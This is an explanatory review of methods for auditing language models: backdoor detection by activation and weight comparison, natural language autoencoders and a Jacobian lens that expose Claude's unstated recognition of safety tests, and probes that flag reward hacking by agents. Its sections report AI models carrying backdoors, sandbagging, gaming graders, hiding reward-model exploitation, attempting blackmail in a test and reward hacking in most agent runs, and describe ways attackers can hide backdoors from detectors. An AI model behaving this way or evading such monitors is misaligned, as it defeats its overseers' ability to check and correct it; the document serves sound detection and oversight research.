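An auditor would also not see the z-score of 204, because they would not have the trigger. In the pool, the highest-scoring group for the Harry Potter model was ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, at about 6. A group of prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored about 3. Neither group sets off the backdoor, so the model's answers would look normal, but together the two groups are a good description of the trigger.

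On eight of the twelve suspects, near misses scored above 1.645 on average, the cut-off that Haselhorst and colleagues use for the top 5%. These high scores would be false alarms for someone monitoring live traffic, but they give someone auditing a model before release a way to start searching for an unknown trigger.

The rankings give clearer clues to some triggers than to others. For the romantic backdoor, the top groups were about bereavement, illness and anxiety, which nearly describes the trigger. For the redistribution backdoor, the high-scoring groups included questions about education policy (3.1) and users who said they were civil rights lawyers (3.0). An auditor might not guess from these that the behaviour requires both a policy question and a federal job. Nobody tested whether a person could work out any trigger from a ranking. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch a search in which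 a language model proposes triggers and tests them, but they did not run it.

When a trigger is a secret string, no other text is close to it in meaning. For the two models with such triggers, the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. These groups indicate that the models' refusals have changed, but they don't help identify the string.

Harmless text can also score as high as a real clue. In a side experiment, Haselhorst and colleagues let the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". The distance score ranked it second, with a z-score of 7.4, but the number "13427" ranked first and a statement of arithmetic ranked third. Bare numbers are probably rare in WildChat, so the reference may never have learned to match the suspect on them.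 An auditor would have to check such cases by hand, and could waste a lot of time on text that is less obviously harmless than a bare number.

### A hidden behaviour or just a fine-tuned topic

To check that some prompts don't score high on every model, Haselhorst and colleagues compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for every other suspect. Most mismatched pairs scored below chance. The exceptions were mainly models with similar backdoors, though the sleeper agent and the model that games its grader also matched for no clear reason. Haselhorst and colleagues report that every matched pair was significant at p < 0.001, but this can hardly be true of DeepSeek, whose nDCG was only about 1.2 standard deviations above chance.

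This control rules out a fault in the pool. A more serious possibility is that the high score on Harry Potter partly reflects the topic of the fine-tuning data rather than the backdoor. Fine-tuning on any topic changes how a model processes it, and the Harry Potter model was trained on near misses with ordinary answers as well as triggers with Voldemort quotes. The signal appeared within a few dozen training steps, while the backdoor still misfired on many prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues take this to mean that the backdoor can be detected before it works reliably, but a score that responds to the topic would also be expected to rise this early. A model fine-tuned only on the near misses would help to separate the two explanations.

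They raise the same problem themselves for the model that games its grader. Its perfect nDCG depends on a single relevant group, which contains prompts that disclose how an automatic grader works. That group was among the clearest cases of a group placed near a trigger by hand. The model's last stage of training was almost entirely coding tasks with automatic graders, so a model that had learned to solve the tasks honestly might have produced the same ranking.

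The result for the sandbagging model, which underperforms on purpose, has a similar weakness. Multiple-choice questions had a z-score of 12.7, so an auditor would know where to look without reading any answers. But fine-tuning a model to do well on multiple-choice questions might also make them stand out.

The suspect models in the censorship tests were ordinary releases, not models deliberately altered for a test. For Qwen2.5, the reference was the base model trained to imitate the chat version, and sensitive Chinese topics ranked first. These topics ranked below average in the same comparison on Llama 2, so the difference comes from something specific to Qwen's training. This result does not show that anyone intended to install censorship. On DeepSeek, no relevant group reached the top ten.

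### Other anchors and attackers who know the method

For the four backdoors they built, Haselhorst and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the anchor, the same model from which they had trained the suspects. This is the easiest case. When they used Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of these suspects, they had to add a layer that translates between the two models' activations, and they matched only one layer, about three-quarters of the way through. The nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the triggers' z-scores fell to between 3 and 4. Part of the loss may come from matching one layer instead of all of them. Few relevant groups reached the top ten, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have learned little.

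An attacker who knows the method can add a training penalty that keeps the suspect model's activations close to those of the public anchor model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor. Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked and the group about Harry Potter ranked first. With a mild penalty on near misses and ordinary prompts, the group fell to rank 31, while the backdoor worked 48% of the time and misfired on 8% of other prompts. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to rank 86, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

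They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without losing the backdoor, but a trigger that works about half the time could still be useful to someone who can try it repeatedly. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss that trigger. They call this test preliminary because it covers one backdoor and one kind of attack.

All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each result comes from a single run. The method needs a new reference model for every suspect, although the experiments took only tens of GPU-hours in total. The method would miss behaviour that is common in the matching prompts, because the reference model would learn to imitate it. It might also miss behaviour whose cause only arises while the suspect model is writing its answer.

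### Directions from the change in weights

Zhong and Raghunathan separate the hidden change from ordinary ones without training anything. Their method, WeightWatch, subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream. It then splits the difference into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

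The parts are ordered from largest σ to smallest. Each part adds the direction u_i to the stream, scaled by σ_i and by the component of the matrix's input along v_i. For example, if σ is 5, v is (1, 0) and u is (0, 1), the input (2, 1) adds (0, 10) to the output. If fine-tuning installed a backdoor, one of the parts with the largest σ may cause it, and the activation should then have an unusually large component along that part's u when the trigger is present.

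The monitor takes the top 20 directions from each matrix, which gives 40 per layer. On ordinary traffic, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction. If the range for one direction is −0.10 to 0.15, a prompt with a token at 0.40 raises an alarm, and the monitor then widens the range to include 0.40. This means it can flag a trigger the first time it appears but may not flag it again. It will also miss a trigger that was already in the traffic used to set the ranges.

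The false-positive rate should fall as the monitor sees more traffic. If n − 1 ordinary prompts have set the range for a direction, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. The method monitors 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model, skipping the last three layers, so the limit after 45,000 prompts is about 5%. The measured rates on backdoored models were lower, between 0.2% and 0.7% on ordinary chats and below 0.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. This is probably because one unusual prompt sets new extremes in several directions at once, so fewer prompts are flagged.

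WeightWatch caught between 98.7% and 100% of triggered prompts on the five Llama 2 models where the length of the activation difference had given uneven results. It could distinguish the backdoor from the safety training because it looks at each direction separately. Activation-matched fine-tuning also worked on the two of these models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested. This suggests that the matching step removes much of the confusion between the backdoor and the safety training, although they used a different anchor and different prompts.

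Zhong and Raghunathan report an overall detection rate of 93% to 100%, but this excludes one model, on which the monitor flagged 27% of prompts and 67% of completed answers. They think this is because the model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats. With rarer trigger words, the figures rose only to 53% and 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

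The results also depend on how well the backdoor was made. In an earlier version of the study, poor training data left some models incoherent, and the monitor flagged 56% and 73% of completed answers for two types of trigger. After Zhong and Raghunathan improved the data and retrained the models, the monitor flagged 100% and 93%.

Results were more mixed for behaviour that depends on a subject rather than a fixed string. Zhong and Raghunathan tested three models that had been trained to forget or suppress certain knowledge, a process called unlearning. WeightWatch flagged 91%, 36% and 95% of answers about the forbidden subjects, with false-positive rates of 0.7% to 1.8% on ordinary chats.

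The same directions can show what an ordinary company emphasised in training. Zhong and Raghunathan had a language model label the conversations at the extremes of each direction for three popular chat models, Qwen, OLMo and Llama. Emojis appeared in the labels of 26 directions for Qwen, and in one or two for the others. Qwen used emojis in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The labels predicted a difference in behaviour, but it was harmless, as most differences an auditor finds will be.

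### Traces on unrelated text

Both methods rely on prompts close enough to the hidden behaviour to produce an unusual activation. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the activations of some fine-tuned models reveal the subject of their training even on unrelated text.

Researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of web text. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations halfway through the layers. Averaging makes small but constant differences detectable. If fine-tuning shifts a direction by 0.1 and the difference varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1, the shift is too small to detect in a single text. The average over 10,000 texts has a standard error of 0.01, so the shift is ten standard errors.

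The researchers then translated the average difference into words and added it to the model's activations to see how its answers changed. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Its average difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", and adding it to the activations changed a joke about a barista into one about "cat coffee".

They gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no information about activations. It gave a largely complete description for only 30% of the models, while the other agent did so for 1%.

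Minder and colleagues see the trace as a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve in training by favouring baking on every input. They tested this by replacing the part of the activation that lay along the trace with the original model's value. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their training data, and two of the three did better on unrelated text.

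Narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace that makes models unrealistically easy to audit. Mixing in one unrelated example for every ten training examples weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject of the fine-tuning. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Many of the models that researchers use to test detectors were narrowly fine-tuned, so high detection rates on them may not carry over to a model whose hidden behaviour came from a small part of a large and varied dataset.

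The problem is probably less severe for activation-matched fine-tuning than for WeightWatch. A constant shift is present on the matching prompts too, so the reference would learn it and the difference would disappear. Haselhorst and colleagues also used nine ordinary examples for every backdoor-related one. Zhong and Raghunathan built their own fully fine-tuned models using data in which half the examples contained a trigger, so the backdoor probably dominates the change in weights. Their success on the five Llama 2 models is stronger evidence, because those models learned the backdoor together with safety training.

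### What if the reference isn't clean?

These comparisons find only differences between two models, so they miss any fault that both share. If someone poisoned the text used to train the base model, the backdoor may already be in its weights, and subtracting those weights from the suspect model's would remove most of the evidence. Training the suspect model to match the anchor's activations on harmless prompts would probably not help either, because it would not remove the anchor's own backdoor. The backdoors in Anthropic's sleeper agent models persisted even through safety training.

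An anchor model from another company is less likely to have the same fault, but the test with Llama 3.1 as the anchor for Qwen gave a much weaker signal. A model closely related to the suspect model gives the clearest signal, but it is also the most likely to have learned from the same poisoned data. Haselhorst and colleagues do not have a rule for choosing between them.

Detection without a reference model is unreliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the suspect model's own weights instead of the change in weights, they caught every triggered prompt on two of the five Llama 2 models but only 6% to 41% on the others, with about 10% false positives on ordinary chats. Even with a reference, an attacker can spoil the weight comparison by reordering the entries of the suspect's residual stream and adjusting its weights to match. The suspect behaves exactly as before, but its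 weights no longer line up with the base model's. The attack is easy to notice because the weights seem to have changed enormously, but noticing it doesn't reveal the backdoor.

An older reference model may still work if it is clean. Minder and colleagues compared ten chat models that had learned false facts with their original base models, instead of with the chat models from just before the false facts were taught. The agent did about equally well, even though the difference also included all the changes from chat training. But narrow fine-tuning had left strong traces in these models, and a subtler change could be much harder to find among those from chat training.

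## Evaluation awareness that Claude did not put into words

A model can learn to recognise safety tests without anyone training it to, so a second model used as the baseline may recognise the same test. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made remarks such as "I think you're testing me" in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Counting such remarks misses the cases where a model recognises a test without saying so.

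When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 before release, researchers used a tool that translates activations into text to look for cases where the model recognized that it was being evaluated but didn't say so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains the tool and reports tests of how reliable its output is.

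### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives one activation h in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R has only the layers up to the one that h came from, which for Opus 4.6 was two-thirds of the way through. It reads z, without seeing h, and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces

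loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is V's description of h

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to small errors.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

If guessing the mean every time gave an average squared error of 0.5, and using the descriptions reduced it to 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation was missing from the rebuilt activations. A faint representation of being tested could be in the missing part, so a description that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that Claude did not recognise one.

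### Why the descriptions can be false

The objective rewards a description only for how well the reconstructor can use it, so in principle the two models could learn a private code in which "blue" stands for a safety test, and rebuild every activation perfectly from text that means nothing to a reader. In some early runs the text became gibberish while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

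But a description can be readable and useful for reconstruction and still be false. The verbaliser described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage never named. An error like this may even help the reconstructor, because the title indicates the right country and period. Deleting true claims from descriptions hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on the right subject hurt more than deleting unrelated ones.

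Some descriptions contained invented details that had no obvious connection to the text. When Claude was writing a couplet about a man and a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the conversation. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. The researchers therefore looked for repeated themes in the descriptions.

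They could check these claims against the text. Nobody can use the text to check a claim about what Claude suspected, and the initial training may have biased such claims. The prompt for the summaries asked Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text breaks off, so the verbaliser first learned one model's guesses about another's processing.

An experiment with random numbers gives better evidence that descriptions can capture something Claude uses. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though it appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at one token, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activation at that token. Odd answers became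 much more common. The edit did not insert the word "odd" or any number, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word in the answer. However, Claude's behaviour in this setting was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

### The blackmail test and 15 others

One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether Claude will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is about to have it replaced and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

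To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded every description. If any of the 50 indicated that Claude was in a test, they counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness. The grader had to distinguish references to a test from descriptions of a task's format. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as a reference to a test because it names a benchmark, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

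They applied this to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability tests. Measured recognition exceeded 5% in ten of the 16, and in seven of those ten Claude never stated that it recognized the test. Stated recognition exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives measured recognition as 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

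The lower of these two figures is more worrying, because a model that recognises a test of whether it will delete important files may be more careful than it would be in real use, making the result too favourable. A model that recognises a famous benchmark can still solve the problem as it would for a customer.

The percentages also depend heavily on the counting rule. If the 50 descriptions were independent, only about 0.6% of them would need to mention a test to produce a rate of 26% per transcript, and reading 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise that rate to 45%. Neighbouring activations are not independent, so the real effect would be smaller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only to compare tests or conditions.

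In the blackmail test, the method found less recognition of the test than Claude openly stated. A sample of fifty tokens from a response of several thousand will often miss the sentence in which Claude mentions the test, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a sentence did not indicate awareness. These are the study's closest equivalent to known cases of recognition, and the method missed them. Its figures for the other tests could therefore be too low as well as too high.

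### Real conversations and rewritten prompts

The researchers could not measure a false-positive rate directly because nobody knows which transcripts Claude recognised as tests. They looked instead at conversations where recognition should be rarer. The method flagged two of 50 internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were discussions about designing evaluations. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary claude.ai conversations whose users had allowed their use for training. Because ordinary chat differs from an alignment test in many ways besides being real, the researchers also included real traffic that had been flagged for harmful content or jailbreaks.

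These controls are better evidence about false alarms than the grader's 97% agreement. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary descriptions, and its errors were independent, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would count as aware. The real conversations show that its errors were much rarer than 1%.

The researchers treated the 4% from Claude Code as an approximate noise floor, so they set the line for the 16 evaluations at 5%. But the 4% is a rough estimate based on two out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. The 16% and 26% would still stand out, but a test just above 5% might not differ from ordinary programming work. Some flags on real conversations that look like false alarms could also be correct, because Claude could mistake a real user for a tester.

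For eleven evaluations, the researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured recognition was the same or lower in all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Both comparisons have the same weakness: the text changes along with Claude's likely suspicions. The verbaliser is also a version of Claude, so if it can work out from an activation roughly what Claude was reading, it could recognise an exam question whether or not Claude had. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion and points out that it makes a related tool hard to evaluate.

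An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. In an example from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a model had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about the word "tree" without using it. An oracle that received the model's activations named both the secret word and the aim of the game. Part of an oracle's standard training is to predict the tokens before or after the ones whose activations it receives, which directly rewards reconstructing the text.

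An auditor can ask an oracle exactly what they want to know, but a question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" also suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%, and one oracle explained an answer about electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question, so if its output mentions a test, that is stronger evidence of evaluation awareness. The researchers speculate that a verbaliser also has less room to draw its own conclusions because it receives only one activation.

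Steering is a better check on text inversion because it leaves the prompt unchanged. Anthropic made a vector by subtracting Claude's activations on an ordinary prompt from those on a matched prompt in which Claude was told it was being tested. On all six evaluations tried, measured recognition rose when this vector was added to the residual stream and fell when it was subtracted. The exam format was still in the prompt when recognition fell, so the verbaliser was not relying on the format alone. However, steering also changes the activation that the verbaliser reads, so the result may show only that the verbaliser can detect a vector the researchers put there.

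In another experiment, researchers planted a hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained it on invented documents, which said that the models used to score its training have certain biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. It exploited these biases and concealed that it was doing so. An AI auditor with an NLA, but no access to the training data, identified this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without an NLA. The NLA's own training text did not contain the invented documents, so this is good evidence that verbalisers can report something hidden in a model, though the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. NLAs trained on a later layer described individual biases but not the idea that connects them.

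### A lens made from average effects

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study from July 2026, uses a Jacobian lens to measure which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later. The lens does not use a second language model.

A small change to the activation h_l at layer l and token t alters the final activation at that token and at every token after it. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one entry for how much each part of the final activation changes per unit change in each part of h_l. On a single prompt, it mixes an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word with whatever use that prompt makes of it. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers average over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

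J_l = average of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(l,t), for all t′ ≥ t

They then apply this matrix and the model's ordinary last step, in which W_U scores every word in the vocabulary:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Suppose activations have two entries, and the last step reads "recipe" from the first and "fake" from the second. A middle-layer activation of (3, 0) would then seem to mean "recipe". But if later layers usually move the contents of the first entry into the second, J_l turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the top word becomes "fake". An older method, the logit lens, skips this correction, and its output is unintelligible in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens's output is also mostly unreadable in the first third of the model.

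Because J_l is a fixed matrix, the lens can't draw its own conclusions about a passage, as a verbaliser might, but its output can still reflect the passage's topic. For example, "fictional" might rank highly because Claude doubts that a situation is real, or because someone is discussing a novel.

The researchers applied the lens while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a version of the blackmail scenario. As Claude read emails about an executive's affair, the top words included "leverage" and "scandal". When it read that the same executive would shut it down, they included "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before Claude's turn began, they included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". These words show that Claude had connected the affair with coercion before it wrote anything, but not that it intended to blackmail anyone. The lens lists words without showing how they relate,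 so "threatening" could describe either what Claude might do or what was happening to it. The lens also produced "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

### Removing the recognition

The researchers then tested whether this recognition affected Claude's behavior. They chose 28 words and word fragments, such as "fictional", "simulation" and "mock", and removed the corresponding directions from the residual stream in the middle layers. Across 30 runs of each of six versions of the scenario, the share of runs in which Claude stated that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs, or 7%.

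The increase is too large to be chance, and it means that a clean result on the original test overstated how well Claude would behave if it believed the situation was real. Claude still refused in the great majority of the altered runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so the result does not show that its good behaviour was just for the testers. Removing 28 directions could also have affected Claude in other ways, which a comparison with removing 28 unrelated directions would have helped to rule out.

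Claude said it recognised the test in 71% of the original runs, but not in the other 29%, about 52 runs. If Claude had not recognised the test in those 52 runs, and would then have attempted blackmail 7% of the time, the chance of seeing no attempts would be about 2%. This suggests that recognition often affected Claude's behaviour even when Claude did not mention it. The calculation assumes that the runs where Claude did not mention the test were spread evenly over the six versions and that the removal had no other effect on blackmail.

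In a clearer example from the same study, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 made-up search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Claude ignored them in its reply and instead described progress in interpretability that it had invented. While Claude was reading the results, the top words in the lens were "fake", "injection", "false" and "fraud". Nothing in the reply showed that Claude had recognised the results as false.

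### When the two methods disagree

The researchers also compared the lens with NLAs on Opus 4.6. In automated audits, the NLA method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions at the start of Claude's turns as showing unstated recognition. The researchers scored each activation by how highly the lens ranked "fictional" and "simulation" relative to 100 unrelated words. This score separated the flagged positions from a sample of the unflagged ones with an AUROC of 0.853.

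This is respectable agreement for a score based on two words, but the lens would not replace the NLA on individual cases. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that passed 1% of unflagged positions would catch about 40 of the 198 flagged ones along with about 940 unflagged ones, and it is not known which method would be right about the 940.

The lens did pass the same group comparisons. Making the prompts more realistic lowered its average score on all eleven evaluations, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. Steering changed the score on all six. Of the 16 evaluations compared with real use, 12 scored higher than Claude Code sessions, but only ten scored higher than claude.ai conversations. The steering result is again the least informative, because adding a vector to an activation changes the score almost automatically if the vector overlaps with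 "fictional" or "simulation".

In one case where the NLA and the lens disagreed, later evidence supported the NLA. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message about late-night despair in Russian. The NLA's output indicated that Claude was treating the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, while the lens gave no Russian-related words that early. Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and they later found faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with answers left in the original language. Claude probably did represent the user as Russian that early, but in a form that the lens could not express as single words.

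The lens has no entry for any concept that needs more than one token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. The researchers cannot make sense of some readings. They also found that automatic processing can bypass the representations the lens measures, and they warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass them too.

### Less to learn from written reasoning

Until recently, laboratories could hope to find most evaluation awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argued that monitoring this reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and answers alone. This method works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning.

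In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic found that their newest models did so less. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's report of a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, which was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning written reasoning about how the model's work will be graded. A measure of written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, so a low figure becomes less reassuring as monitorability falls.

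Anthropic had reported in June that the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat denser than that of earlier models and contained more jargon, and that the model did not always state its awareness of being tested. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is a more basic problem than dense reasoning, which is hard to read but still written down.

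Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work to research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Another reason is that investigators increasingly need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did something wrong, including in recent cases where Claude attacked real computer systems.

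NLAs suit such investigations better than they suit routine monitoring. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this about the practical limit for one transcript, and rule out describing every token during a model's training. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer once someone has computed J_l, and a linear probe needs even less computation.

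## Probes that screen the work of AI agents

Because a linear probe adds little computation, a developer can run one on everything an AI agent does. An agent is a language model that does a task by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next, sometimes for hours. People can't read all of this work. Anthropic's recent investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026).

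Goodfire wanted to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its score without doing the task. An agent might find the answer key, tamper with the program that grades it, or copy a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem itself. Copying from memory comes closest to a hidden anomaly in Christiano's sense. A remembered program can be identical to one the agent worked out, so the finished file doesn't show how the agent produced it.

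### From toy code to a monitor

The probe's direction is the difference in mean activations between two sets of paired, simple synthetic code examples. One pair might contain a function that sorts a list and a function that hard-codes the one answer its test expects. The monitor scores an agent's activations along this direction while the agent works.

A direction from toy code could easily reflect something trivial, such as short functions or fixed numbers, so Goodfire searched ordinary web text for the passages that activated it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers that do well on a speed test but are otherwise slow. Another described an image model that had to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by hiding the information it would need in a nearly invisible signal. Both passages are about gaming a measure and neither is code, so the direction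 evidently captures more than a coding style.

But both passages discuss cheating rather than show a model doing it. Like the deception probes that flagged harmless fiction, this probe might respond to the topic of cheating. It could then flag an honest agent that reads a bug report about a leaked answer key or warns its user that a test is easy to game. The search also doesn't establish the headline's claim that models "know" they are reward hacking, since a direction can track cheating without the model regarding it as wrong.

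Goodfire reports that the probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught hacks that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning. This is a reason to use both methods, but it doesn't show that probes are the better monitor. If a language model finds 80 of 100 hacks and a probe finds 50, the probe may still catch ten that the model missed. The probe's value then depends on how many honest runs it flags along with those ten. Someone also has to confirm that the extra cases are hacks. If an agent opened an answer key, the log shows the command, but an agent that copies an answer from memory runs no command that the log could record.

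Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent evidence matters. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) compared ways of predicting from a model's unfinished reasoning whether its final answer would be harmful. A linear probe on the activations did better than human readers, fine-tuned text classifiers and strong language models, and it needed as few as 100 training examples. The probe predicted harmful answers, not reward hacking, but the result makes it more plausible that activations contain usable information that readers of the reasoning don't get.

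### Wrong but not rare

Goodfire tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents, and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Its description of typical cases includes reasoning about hidden tests, which a stricter judge might not count unless the agent acted on it. Even at half these rates, reward hacking would be common.

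This is a serious problem for any detector that learns what is normal from the traffic. Suppose honest runs centre on 0 along some direction and hacks centre on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A developer fits a mean and standard deviation to all the unlabelled traffic and flags any run more than two standard deviations from the mean.

| Share of runs that are hacks | Mean of all runs | Standard deviation | Hacks flagged | Honest runs flagged |
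|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 1.15 | 95% | 2% |
| 96% | 3.84 | 1.27 | 1% | 90% |

The activations of each kind of run are the same in both rows. The detector works well when hacks are rare, but when they make up 96% of runs, it flags nearly all the honest runs and misses the hacks. More data would not help, and neither would a robust estimate of the mean, which only protects against a corrupted minority. Clustering would have the same problem if the developer discarded the smaller cluster.

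An outlier score measures how unusual a run is, which is a good guide to whether the run is wrong only when most runs are good. The developer can avoid this problem by using a trusted set of runs in which the agent demonstrably did the task. With hacking rates like these, a random sample of past runs would include too many hacks, so each run in the set has to be checked individually.

Goodfire's direction doesn't depend on how often agents hack, because it comes from labelled code rather than agents' runs. The threshold for flagging a run might still depend on how often they hack. If a developer set it so that 1% of recent runs exceeded it, the monitor would flag 1% of runs even when 96% were hacks.

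A high rate of hacking also makes precision misleading by inflating it, the opposite of the effect in the first section's base-rate example. When 96% of runs are hacks, a probe that flags every run has 96% precision. A probe's precision is therefore meaningful only if it exceeds 96% or the probe also has a low false-positive rate on honest runs.

The response to an alarm should also depend on how common alarms are. Goodfire suggests pausing runs in which an agent is hacking, and using the alarms to find broken environments and impossible tasks that encourage hacking. Pausing makes sense when alarms are occasional, but if most runs trigger one, it would stop most of the work. The probe is then more useful for finding tasks that need repair.

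### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a more elaborate detector that combines SAEs with probes. They added two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to each of three small models: Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the control adapter on ordinary instructions and answers, and the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of answers that exploit the way a task is scored.

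For each of the last four layers, an SAE converts the residual stream at every token into features. The method then standardises the features, compresses them to their main directions of variation, and applies logistic regression to get a probability of hacking. It averages these probabilities over the tokens and then over the layers, and flags the answer if the final average is at least 0.5.

The probes learned only from the two pure adapters. Wilhelm and colleagues tested them on new adapters for which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the training examples were hacks, using GPT-4o's verdict on each written answer as the truth. They report F1, which combines precision with the true-positive rate:

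F1 = 2 × precision × true-positive rate / (precision + true-positive rate)

F1 on the mixed adapters ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The monitor scored between 0.862 and 0.941 on the 90% adapters, but if nine in ten of their answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.947. The control adapters all scored 1.000, even though there are no true positives when a model never hacks, so a perfect F1 for hacks is impossible. The scores therefore almost certainly also count correct "no hack" verdicts, and readers can't tell from them how often the monitor flagged an honest answer.

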